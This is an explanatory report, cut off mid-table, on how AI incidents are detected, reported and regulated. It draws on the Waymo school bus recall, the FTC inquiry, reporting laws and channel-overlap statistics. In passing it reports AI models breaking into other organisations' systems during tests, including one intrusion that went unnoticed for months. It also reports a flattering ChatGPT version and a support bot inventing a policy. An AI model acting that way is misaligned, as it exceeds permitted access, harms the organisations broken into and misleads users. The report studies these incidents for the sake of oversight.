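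Austin's school district had the best outside evidence but did not realise it for weeks. Cameras on its buses film vehicles that pass while the stop sign is out, and the district mails a ticket to the registered owner, which for a driverless car is Waymo LLC, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* notes. The district's drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, an assistant chief of the district's police said the Atlanta case had prompted staff to go through the film, where they found the violations.

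NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the school district had mailed more than 6,700 tickets since August. Waymo's 19 were about 0.3% of that total, so a clerk processing tickets one at a time would have had little reason to notice a pattern. Waymo should have noticed it more easily, because every ticket it received concerned its own software. But a company may treat a ticket as a bill and send it to whoever handles payments. On 29 October the district wrote to Waymo, asking it to pay $2,100 in unpaid fines and fix the problem.

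The next day Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a software fix ahead of the normal schedule. The company told Austin ISD on 5 November that it had made software updates. On 20 November the district replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that it had now counted 19 violations, five of them since Waymo's message. In one, a car drove on while a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets for about four hours each morning and afternoon, but Waymo declined.

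The district's evidence could not yet support its conclusion that the updates were not working. Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, so all five violations behind that conclusion could have involved cars still running the old software. Waymo could have avoided the misunderstanding by telling the district when every car would have the update.

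On 2 December, eight days after NHTSA's email, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, and the agency's formal request followed a day later. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, a report on an earlier recall, explains that US law requires a notice even when the manufacturer has already repaired the defect. The recall put the company's chronology and its explanation of the cause on the public record.

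In early December, Waymo tested two cars around seven of the district's buses for four hours. A district official told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*) that another two or three violations followed. By mid-January 2026 the total was 24.

The fix may still have helped. Austin had recorded about 1.5 violations a week before it. Between mid-November and mid-January, a period with roughly six weeks of school, there were five violations, compared with the nine expected at the old rate. Even if nothing had changed, there would be about a one-in-nine chance of seeing five or fewer, so the figures suggest an improvement but do not establish one. The five violations also show that the fix was not the complete repair the district had asked for.

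At least one of the later violations had a cause that the recall could not have fixed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives preliminary findings from the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote human assistant, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

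Waymo had defined its defect by the cause, software that put too much weight on not blocking other vehicles. On that definition, the company had dealt with the defect once every car had the update. NHTSA's December letter defined the problem by the behaviour, any passing of a school bus while it loads or unloads passengers. This definition also covers the Michigan assistant's mistake and the Atlanta passings from before the August release. An organisation that wants to know whether an incident is over should count every instance of the behaviour, because it endangers people whatever the cause.

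The NTSB added another Austin case, from 25 March 2026, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

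Waymo replied that it had received no tickets since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging for Austin, where every bus has a camera, but it means less in places without such cameras, because nobody there would mail a ticket. Waymo's cars film every encounter with a school bus, and a count from those records would be better evidence than the number of tickets.

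### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Waymo inquiry concerned one behaviour of one product. In the summer of 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began a much wider inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) connects the inquiry with security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. By then both had announced that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

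On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each runs to more than 50 pages and covers documents on security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency planned to send demands to other organisations later. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

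The request for marketing materials follows from the FTC's power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. The agency can examine, for example, whether a company told customers its product was safe when the company's own records suggested otherwise. A company that detected an incident quickly and repaired the damage may still have trouble with the FTC because of what its website promised at the time. Its staff therefore need to save public statements along with the transcripts.

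The FTC has approved a resolution that simplifies the use of compulsory demands in AI investigations, described in the New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services*. The FTC can also study a whole industry. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies that offer chatbots to explain, among other things, how they limit harm to children and enforce their own rules. The answers let the agency compare companies that can't see each other's records. If six of them search conversations for signs of self-harm and the seventh does not, the seventh may first learn that its practice is unusual when the FTC sends a follow-up letter.

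### What inquiries find and what they miss

Mandatory disclosure reveals facts that no other channel does. The law requires a recall report to include a chronology, so the public knows when Waymo recorded its first event, how the software made its decisions, and which committee approved the fix and when. No comparable document exists for Meta's data exposure in March 2026, and nobody outside the company knows how Meta discovered it.

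Inquiries are slow, however, and a company that relied on the regulator to point out its faults would leave them in use for months. NHTSA opened its file 25 days after the Atlanta passing, sent its formal request 47 days after that, and allowed Waymo 48 days to answer. The earlier Waymo inquiry took 14 months, and CNA reports that the agency closed it without further action after two recalls.

A company may already know about the fault a regulator asks about. In the earlier case, Waymo wrote that before NHTSA's inquiry began, it had identified collisions with chains and gates as a weakness and was working on updates. This is the company's own account, but even if it is accurate, the inquiry was useful because the public learned of the fault through it.

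Companies that face fines and lawsuits also answer carefully. Lawyers check every sentence, and people who might have written "we missed this for a month" choose something safer. In its recall report, Waymo concedes that driving past a stopped school bus may increase the risk of a collision, but adds that no collision occurred, that the car's sensors were fully working throughout, and that the Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. All of this is relevant, and the five drivers who passed the bus on 12 January show that the comparison is fair. But the report was not written to explain why Waymo took until late October to reach a decision about a fault that had been on the roads since mid-September.

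### Reports that an organisation owes

Some laws instead require the organisation to report to the authority. The table lists the main rules for AI incidents and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is older and covers far more organisations.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
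| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | A serious incident that involves the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; updates every 4 weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolution | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority such as the police |
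| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A serious safety incident that involves such a model | 72 hours | A new state office that monitors incidents |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Any organisation that decides how personal data is used | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | The national data protection authority |

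If a data breach is likely to create a high risk for the people concerned, the organisation must also tell them without undue delay. Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows a provider to send an incomplete first report and complete it later, so the two-day limit is easier to meet than it looks.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applied most duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Another proposal published the same day would extend the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches likely to create a high risk. Neither proposal has legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, so a compliance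 team should take its dates from the current consolidated text of each law.

Unlike the other rules, the EU code of practice also covers how developers find out about serious incidents. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI developers' safety practices, signatories must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, so relying only on their own monitoring falls short of the commitment. They must also give users, third parties and companies that build on their models clear ways to report incidents, and keep the documentation for at least five years.

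The institute's comparison, whose latest entries date from October 2025, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though they may have had internal ones. OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had round-the-clock contact points with government agencies for particular kinds of risk. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required companies to remove unlawful content promptly and report it to the authorities.

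The US federal government has also moved towards a reporting duty. In October 2026 its new Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC chairman co-chairs, announced that the whole industry must report incidents immediately and repair the damage, according to Curi. "Immediately" is harder to plan for than 72 hours, because it doesn't specify how much an organisation may check before it reports.

### The moment of awareness

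Most of these deadlines run from awareness, the point at which the law treats an organisation as knowing of an incident. Suppose a patient emails a European hospital at 4 pm on a Friday to say that its appointment chatbot has shown her another patient's test results. Because of a long weekend, nobody opens the mailbox until 10 am on Tuesday. At 3 pm on Wednesday, an engineer finds the conversation in the logs and confirms her report.

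| Moment from which the GDPR's 72 hours might run | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The email arrives, Friday 4 pm | Monday 4 pm |
| Someone reads it, Tuesday 10 am | Friday 10 am |
| An engineer confirms the breach, Wednesday 3 pm | Saturday 3 pm |

European data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware when it is reasonably certain that a breach has happened, and they allow a short investigation first. On that reading, the hospital's 72 hours, which include weekends, probably end on Saturday. Planning for Friday would still be wise, because the authority may decide that the hospital was reasonably certain as soon as somebody read a detailed complaint with a screenshot.

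Monday's deadline passed before anyone had read the email. It is the least likely to apply, but the hospital can't simply dismiss it, because the same authorities expect organisations to have arrangements for detecting breaches promptly. A complaints mailbox left unread for 90 hours is poor evidence of such arrangements, and the hospital might have to justify the delay even if it reported on time. The delay would be even harder to justify if the hospital had promised patients an answer within a day.

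A four-day delay matters less under longer deadlines. It takes up about a quarter of the 15 days that Article 73 normally allows and 40% of the ten days allowed after a death, but it exceeds the two-day limit if the law counts from arrival.

Article 73 can leave companies that sell AI systems with less time to report an incident. Its 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (the organisation using the system) becomes aware. If a bank learns on the 1st of the month that its credit-scoring software has caused a serious incident and tells the vendor on the 9th, the vendor may have only seven days left. The Act requires deployers to inform the provider immediately, but a vendor would do well to put a contact address and a time limit for notice in the contract too.

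Under US vehicle law, the duty to report depends even more on what happens inside the company. A manufacturer must notify NHTSA once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety. Waymo's engineers understood the school bus fault in October, a committee approved the fix on 30 October, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. On a strict reading, a company that rushes out a fix for cars that pass school buses could be said to have already decided that safety is at stake. Waymo could answer that it was still comparing the risk with the risk from human drivers. Dated notes of who knew what, and when, would help either side make its case.

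### Failures below the legal thresholds

Few of the failures at AI developers and their customers since 2023 would have triggered any rule in the table, even if all the rules had been in force. Air Canada's chatbot gave a false answer about a fare, and Cursor's support bot invented a policy, but neither incident involved a high-risk system or a data breach. The flattering version of ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people, but SB 53 would probably not have covered it.

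The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. Deception by a model counts if the model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Claude's intrusions into real organisations in 2026 injured nobody, so they probably fell outside the definition, although they were among the most serious AI incidents of the year.

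The victim of an intrusion may instead have to report it. If an AI agent broke into a database that held personal data about people in the EU, the company that owns the database may have to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the company had noticed nothing, like the victims of Claude's intrusions, its deadline may start when the developer tells it, so the developer should include the dates, the systems involved and the data its agent reached. Meta's data exposure in March 2026 may also have counted as a breach under the GDPR, if it included Europeans' data and put them at risk.

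In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting laws based on the resources used to train a model can't account for AI agents, whose risk depends on how much they may do unsupervised, what tools they have and where people use them. They also note that the developer of an open-weight model often can't observe what goes wrong on other people's machines, and they want reporting duties along the whole supply chain. They say the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that cheaper reporting and clear rules on conflicts of interest would help.

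If wider duties required a small clinic to report every wrong answer from its note-taking tool, the clinic would spend time on forms, and the authority would have trouble finding the serious cases among thousands of trivial ones. Engineers face the same problem when they set the threshold for an alarm, but they can adjust an alarm in an afternoon, whereas changing a law can take years.

### Lessons from nine other industries

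Other industries have worked on incident reporting for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study by researchers at the think tank RAND, examines reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It compares the systems' designs but does not measure which prevent more accidents, so its advice is about which designs suit which purposes.

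Wei and Heim first advise separating learning from punishment. Few reporting systems can both help people avoid future accidents and hold someone responsible for past ones, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer their mistakes. They suggest that policymakers who want both may need two systems, such as a voluntary one for sharing information and another in which citizens' reports can lead to an audit. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FTC's demands are mostly about responsibility. The US still has little for AI that resembles aviation's voluntary reporting programmes.

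They also advise collecting reports from several groups of people, since each sees different things. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, with separate ones for aviation workers such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. A 2015 study estimated that the agency received reports of 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others supplied some. Air traffic staff accounted for 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that somebody else had already sent in.

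Wildlife strikes are easier to count than AI failures because a bird leaves a dent or a carcass, and the crew usually knows what happened. A bank's customers may not know that software refused their loan, so AI incidents are unlikely to approach a 91% reporting rate, even if an authority provides many forms for reporting them. Pesticides are probably a closer comparison, because the harm is spread thinly across farm workers and consumers who may not connect an illness with its cause. Wei and Heim describe a large pesticide reporting network that includes poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, state governments and international bodies.

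More routes also mean that reports about one event end up in different places. Wei and Heim discuss a common reporting standard that would let government, companies and non-profit organisations exchange records while keeping their own systems. Such a standard could have helped in Austin, where the tickets were public records with a date, a place and footage, but went only to the company that owned the car. If the district had sent copies to NHTSA, the regulator could have had several Austin cases on file when it opened its inquiry in October, instead of one video from Atlanta.

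## How the channels compare in number, speed and overlap

No published count seems to follow one set of AI failures through all five channels. Existing counts draw on different sources, and two of them differ widely on the share of incidents found by monitoring. Internal monitoring found 5% of the 480 public incidents in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*. According to Chen and colleagues, automated monitors found 61.7% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services.

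### Why the two counts disagree

The 480 incidents come from the AI Incident Database. The study started with 1,365 records, kept cases from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the oversight of systems already in use, and dropped scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and deliberate misuse. Of the 480, 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits, and 24 through internal monitoring.

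Chen and colleagues used Microsoft's own incident records from June 2020 to February 2024, which hold hundreds of thousands of entries on generative AI.

| Collection | Found by monitoring | Found some other way |
|---|---|---|
| 480 incidents in a public database | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| Microsoft's generative AI services | 61.7% | 38.3% |
| Microsoft's other cloud services | 86.3% | 13.7% |

The biggest difference is probably that Microsoft's records include the failures a company catches and fixes in private, which seldom reach a public database.

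A rough calculation shows how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose monitors really found 61.7% of all AI incidents and outsiders found the rest. The public database would still show 5% if an incident that outsiders found were about 31 times as likely to become public as one that a monitor found:

(61.7 ÷ 38.3) ÷ (24 ÷ 456) ≈ 31

That is easy to believe. It would be enough for 0.1% of the monitors' incidents and 3.1% of the others to become public.

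The channels also tend to find different kinds of failure. Among Microsoft's high-severity generative AI incidents, 49.8% were slow or partly unavailable services and 35.7% were failed deployments, such as a customer's customised model that did not go live on time. The other 14.5% involved bad output, with 10.7% being poor answers and 3.8% content filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. Monitoring detects slow services and failed deployments well, but an hour's slowdown seldom gets into a public database of harms.

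Microsoft's "people" include its own engineers as well as customers, and Chen and colleagues do not separate the two. If engineers made half of those reports, outsiders would have found only about 19% of the incidents, and the factor of 31 would become 80. The share of human reports is also high partly because the services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Microsoft's monitors have presumably improved since early 2024.

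Both collections contain only failures that somebody found, so neither shows what share of all failures each channel catches.

The study of 480 incidents rated 87.5% of the 24 internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty in the EU's AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the others. Much of this gap may come from how the study judged compliance. It relied on two signs, keywords about monitoring in the reports and the method used to detect the incident, so an incident that monitoring had found was likely to count as evidence of monitoring. The study also warns that 24 cases are few and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general.

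### False alarms, routing and repair at Microsoft

Microsoft's records allow a direct comparison of what happens after a monitor raises an incident and after a person does.

| | Raised by monitors | Reported by people |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, generative AI services | 11.0% | 6.6% |
| False alarms, other cloud services | 3.8% | 4.8% |

In the older cloud services, monitors gave slightly fewer false alarms than people did, but in generative AI they gave more. This suggests that the problem was the newer monitors and their thresholds, such as the rule about failed calls, rather than automation itself. Out of 1,000 generative AI incidents, monitors would raise 617, about 68 of them false alarms, and people would report 383, about 25 of them false alarms.

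Incidents detected by monitors reached the right team at the first attempt 90.7% of the time, compared with 85.7% for those reported by people. The gap may be this small because many of the people were engineers who knew the services. Customers of a hospital or an airline would probably do less well.

Microsoft publishes its repair times only in a unit it does not define. Generative AI incidents took an average of 1.12 units to bring under control, about 72% longer than the 0.65 for other incidents. The difference held at every severity level, and whether a monitor or a person had raised the incident. Chen and colleagues suggest that the causes of generative AI incidents are harder to find, since gibberish from a model can come from a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse. Quick improvised fixes also dealt with a smaller share of incidents in generative AI (22.4%) than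 in other services (54.7%).

Engineers fixed incidents faster when monitors had detected them, but repair times don't show how long a failure ran before anyone noticed it. A silent failure can go unnoticed for most of the time it is running.

### How long failures go unnoticed

Bajaj reports detection times for 36 public incidents taken from court documents, regulators' files, research papers, postmortems and the press. The failure was silent in 19 of them (53%).

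| Type of failure | Example | Cases | Silent | Median time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Servers run out of memory | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Integration | A chatbot draws on outdated documents | 10 | 4 | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance | A model invents legal citations | 13 | 8 | 72 hours |
| Model drift | A supplier changes its model unannounced | 4 | 2 | 120 hours |
| Evaluation | Tests no longer resemble real use | 5 | 5 | 720 hours |
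| All | | 36 | 19 | 72 hours |

Bajaj also invented 14 cases to fill out the categories. The counts in the table exclude them, but the median times for infrastructure, integration and drift may include some. The medians for safety and compliance and for evaluation use only real cases, but just 13 and five respectively.

The order makes sense because a server that runs out of memory returns errors within seconds, while a bad test keeps producing good scores. The size of the gap is less certain. Bajaj describes it as six orders of magnitude, but 720 hours is 360 times two hours, or between two and three orders of magnitude.

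The 53% is also a rough figure. The 36 cases are not a random sample, and even if they were, the true share could lie between about 37% and 68%. Bajaj alone judged which cases were silent. A second expert checked 20 of the 36 cases, but only for the type of failure. All five evaluation failures are silent by definition, because they are failures in the measurements themselves. Without them, 14 of 31 cases were silent, or 45%.

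The true median is probably longer than 72 hours, since no collection can include the failures that nobody has found yet.

### Whether public records show the trend

A public database that misses most incidents could still show whether a technology is getting safer, if the share it misses stays steady. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on self-driving cars. California requires all companies testing these cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage once a year, so the state's records are close to a full count.

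The AI Incident Database had between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. Abraham and colleagues used each source separately to put every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to the level and direction of the numbers. The two classifications matched in 13 of 85 months (15.3%), compared with about eight months (9.7%) expected by chance.

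Statisticians express such a result as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Gaps in the database are a more obvious problem than late reporting. The database had no incident in more than half of the months, while the state had at least one collision in every month. The average delay between an event and its report was 170 days, but shifting one series against the other by up to six months produced no significant correlation, so late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch.

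The comparison has some weaknesses. Abraham and colleagues give the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85, so either the dates or the number of months must be wrong. The state's records include minor bumps that no journalist would write about, so their trend might differ from that of a database of serious accidents. The test also covers only one technology in one state. It is still the best check available, because hardly any other use of AI has compulsory reports to compare with.

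Abraham and colleagues then read the database's reports themselves, using what they knew of the industry, and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in California in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They conclude that experts can get more from the data than a statistical method can. That is plausible, but people who know the industry could have named those events without the database.

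Raw counts are hard to compare partly because they depend on how many people use a system, how often it fails and how often somebody reports the failure. The number of self-driving incidents in the database stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024 while the cars drove more, so the rate per million miles fell, though the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Entries can also cover very different numbers of cases. Of the entries that Mengesha and colleagues found about chatbots and self-harm, the two for 2024 concerned one person each, while the 12 for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

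Comparing companies by their entries in incident databases is also unreliable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies tell their investors, notes that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

### Estimating what nobody saw

An organisation can estimate how many incidents it missed if it records every channel that found each incident. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

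Suppose monitoring found 40 incidents in a year and users reported 30, and that 12 incidents were in both groups. Monitoring had therefore found 12 of the users' 30, or 40%. If those 30 are typical, monitoring found 40% of all incidents, and 40 is 40% of 100. In general,

total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

Together the two channels found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 incidents, so an estimated 42 happened without anyone in the organisation knowing.

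With an overlap of only 12, the estimate is imprecise, and the usual margin of error puts the total between about 65 and 130. Staff must also recognise when two reports concern the same incident, which is hard if the complaint lacks a date or a product version. If they miss three of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 133.

The method also assumes that the two channels are independent, meaning that an incident found by one channel is no more likely than any other incident to be found by the second. Usually it is more likely, because some failures are obvious to everyone. For example, an organisation might have a true total of 200 incidents, of which 40 are obvious and 160 are subtle.

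| | Conspicuous (40) | Subtle (160) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring finds | 80%, or 32 | 5%, or 8 | 40 |
| Users report | 55%, or 22 | 5%, or 8 | 30 |
| Both find | 17.6 | 0.4 | 18 |

Each channel finds as many incidents as before, but the overlap is now 18, so the formula gives an estimated total of 1,200 ÷ 18, or about 67. The organisation would conclude that it had missed about 15 incidents, when it had actually missed 148.

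A report in one channel can also lead to a report in another. A news story may prompt users to complain, or an engineer who hears of a complaint may search the logs and record the fault as found by monitoring. Both add to the overlap and lower the estimate. If staff record what prompted each report, they can leave these cases out of the overlap.

Some links between channels instead make the estimate too high. If monitors watch only for outages and users complain only about wrong answers, the two channels will share few incidents. With three shared incidents, the estimate would be 400. But conspicuous failures and copied reports, which increase the overlap, are probably more common, so it is safer to treat the result as a minimum. The estimate also can't include incidents that neither channel could find, such as a wrongful loan refusal that the applicant believes was fair.

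Dividing the incidents into similar groups and estimating each group's total separately reduces the error. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) records which reporting systems knew of each deadly incident and estimates the unreported ones by period or region. In the invented example, splitting would give the right answer on average (32 × 22 ÷ 17.6 = 40 conspicuous incidents and 8 × 8 ÷ 0.4 = 160 subtle ones). But with an average overlap of 0.4, the two channels usually have no subtle incidents in common, and the formula then has no answer for the group the organisation knows least about.

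Health researchers have long used overlapping lists of patients to estimate how many cases the lists missed. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) looks at ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rate was 0.57 cases per 100,000 people a year among those deployed to the war and 0.38 among the rest. After an adjustment for missed cases, the rates were 0.76 and 0.44, so the excess among deployed personnel rose from 50% to 73%. The lists had missed a larger share of cases among deployed personnel, and an AI company should expect a similar imbalance when its users complain more readily in some countries than in others. Estimates of the number of cases among deployed personnel ranged from 40 to 53 across six statistical methods, so the result depends a good deal on the method.

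### What several channels catch together

How much an organisation gains from having several channels also depends on how independent they are. Suppose monitoring catches 60% of incidents, staff catch 30% and users catch 30%. If the three are independent, the probability that all of them miss an incident is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196, so together they catch about 80%.

| How the channels relate | Share caught by at least one |
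|---|---|
| Staff and users notice only what monitoring also notices | 60% |
| Half of all incidents are easier for every channel to catch | 66% |
| The channels are independent | 80% |
| The channels overlap as little as possible | 100% |

(The second row assumes that monitoring catches 95% of the easier half and 25% of the harder half, and that staff and users each catch 55% and 5%.)

In the worst case, two extra channels only confirm failures that monitoring would have found on its own. That confirmation still has some value, because a second report makes a false alarm less likely.

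A channel is therefore useful for the incidents it finds that the others miss, which its total count measures poorly. In the independent case, improving monitoring from 60% to 70% raises the combined share from 80% to 85%. Adding a new channel that catches just 10% of incidents instead raises the share from 80% to 90%, if the others miss all of those incidents. Random rechecks of refused benefit claims might be such a channel. They are slow and find few cases, but nobody else would have reported most of those cases.

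An organisation can measure what each channel adds to detection by counting the incidents that only that channel found, using the same records as for the overlap estimate. If a company's user reports revealed 30 incidents and monitoring had already found 28 of them, the reports add little to detection, and staff should ask whether people with other kinds of problem have a way to report them.

### Computer break-ins and fraud

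Cybersecurity, an older field, has regular counts of how organisations learn of incidents. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the break-ins that Mandiant, a security firm that is part of Google, investigated in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from an outside body in 34%, and heard from the attackers in 14%. In 2024, victims found the evidence themselves in 43% of cases and heard from an outside body in another 43%.

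Mandiant's 52% and the public database's 5% cover different kinds of cases, so they don't show that AI companies are ten times worse than everyone else at finding their own failures. Mandiant's clients hire it in private, and many of their cases never reach the press, so its figure is more like Microsoft's count than the database's. Mandiant's figure also leaves out small break-ins that a company's own staff dealt with.

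Victims found more of the break-ins themselves in 2025, but median dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside before anyone notices, rose from 11 to 14. The median was nine days when the victim discovered the break-in and 25 when an outsider did. Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to espionage and to North Korean workers who had got jobs under false pretences. Cases of each type had a median of 122 days. An organisation that tracks only the share of incidents it finds itself could miss a slowdown like this.

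One kind of hidden access lasted an average of 393 days, so companies that kept logs for the standard 90 days could not work out how the intruder had got in. AI developers have the same problem with test transcripts. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had carried out an intrusion in January, which it could not have found if it had deleted the transcripts after 90 days.

Fraud by employees is a closer match for silent AI failures, because the books usually look normal. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found no attempt at concealment in only 11% of them.

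| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |

Tips uncovered the most frauds. Automated monitoring caught few, but it took a little over half as long as tips did. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%, so employee tips led to roughly a quarter of all discoveries. The survey may undercount the frauds that monitoring catches, since a payment that software blocks on the first day probably never reaches a fraud examiner. Monitoring may be faster because it catches simpler frauds.

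Neither of the AI counts has a comparable figure for employees. Chen and colleagues count engineers and customers together, and the study of 480 public incidents has no category for staff who speak up. The case of the testers who distrusted the flattering version of ChatGPT suggests that staff may be as important in detecting AI incidents as they are in detecting fraud, but nobody has measured this.

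ACFE also compared organisations with and without a formal way to report fraud, such as a hotline or a web form. The median fraud lasted 11 months in organisations with one and 17 months in those without. Organisations that set up a hotline probably have better controls in general, so the hotline may not explain the whole six-month difference. Of the tips now made through these channels, 46% come by web form, 34% by email and 23% by telephone hotline, and some people use more than one.

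## Intake paths and urgency for each channel

After a report arrives through a hotline or web form, someone has to read it, assess it and pass it to a person who can stop the failure. An intake path sets out in advance, for one channel, who receives the report, what they record, what the organisation saves and by when someone must act.

### Why a single queue fails

The simplest arrangement is one queue that staff work through in order of arrival. Suppose a company's queue holds 300 reports on Monday morning: 280 conversations that a classifier flagged over the weekend, 18 customer complaints, a journalist's question and a regulator's letter. One employee can deal with 20 an hour, so the queue takes 15 hours to clear and the average wait is about seven and a half. The journalist may have published by then, whereas dealing with the question first would have delayed the reports ahead of it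 by three minutes.

Sorting reports by severity would help, but someone has to read a report to judge how severe it is, and the information varies by channel. An alert contains exact numbers but no information about who was hurt. A customer can describe the damage but often leaves out the product version. False alarm rates also differ widely, as Microsoft's and Amazon's figures show. An employee who has just dismissed 200 harmless conversations will probably expect the next item to be harmless too.

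Some reports need restricted access. Someone who accuses a manager of hiding test results can't use a queue that the manager reads, and a patient's complaint may include a diagnosis. Other reports create legal duties. A customer's email can start a 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, and after a regulator's letter, the company must stop deleting relevant records.

A queue designed for ordinary computer faults may also have no suitable label for an AI failure. In its guidance on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft says that security teams traditionally sort incidents by whether they affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions fits none of these categories, so staff file the case under "other", where it is hard to find later.

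### A path for each channel

No published standard seems to set out all five paths together. The table below combines the cases in the earlier sections, Microsoft's guidance, and advice from *When the Playbook Breaks* (2026), by Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, who are security consultants at Deloitte Italy. The deadlines are suggestions, and nobody has tested the scheme as a whole.

| Channel | Who receives the report | What the first record must hold | What to save before any repair | First decision and its deadline | Usual misrouting |
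|---|---|---|---|---|---|
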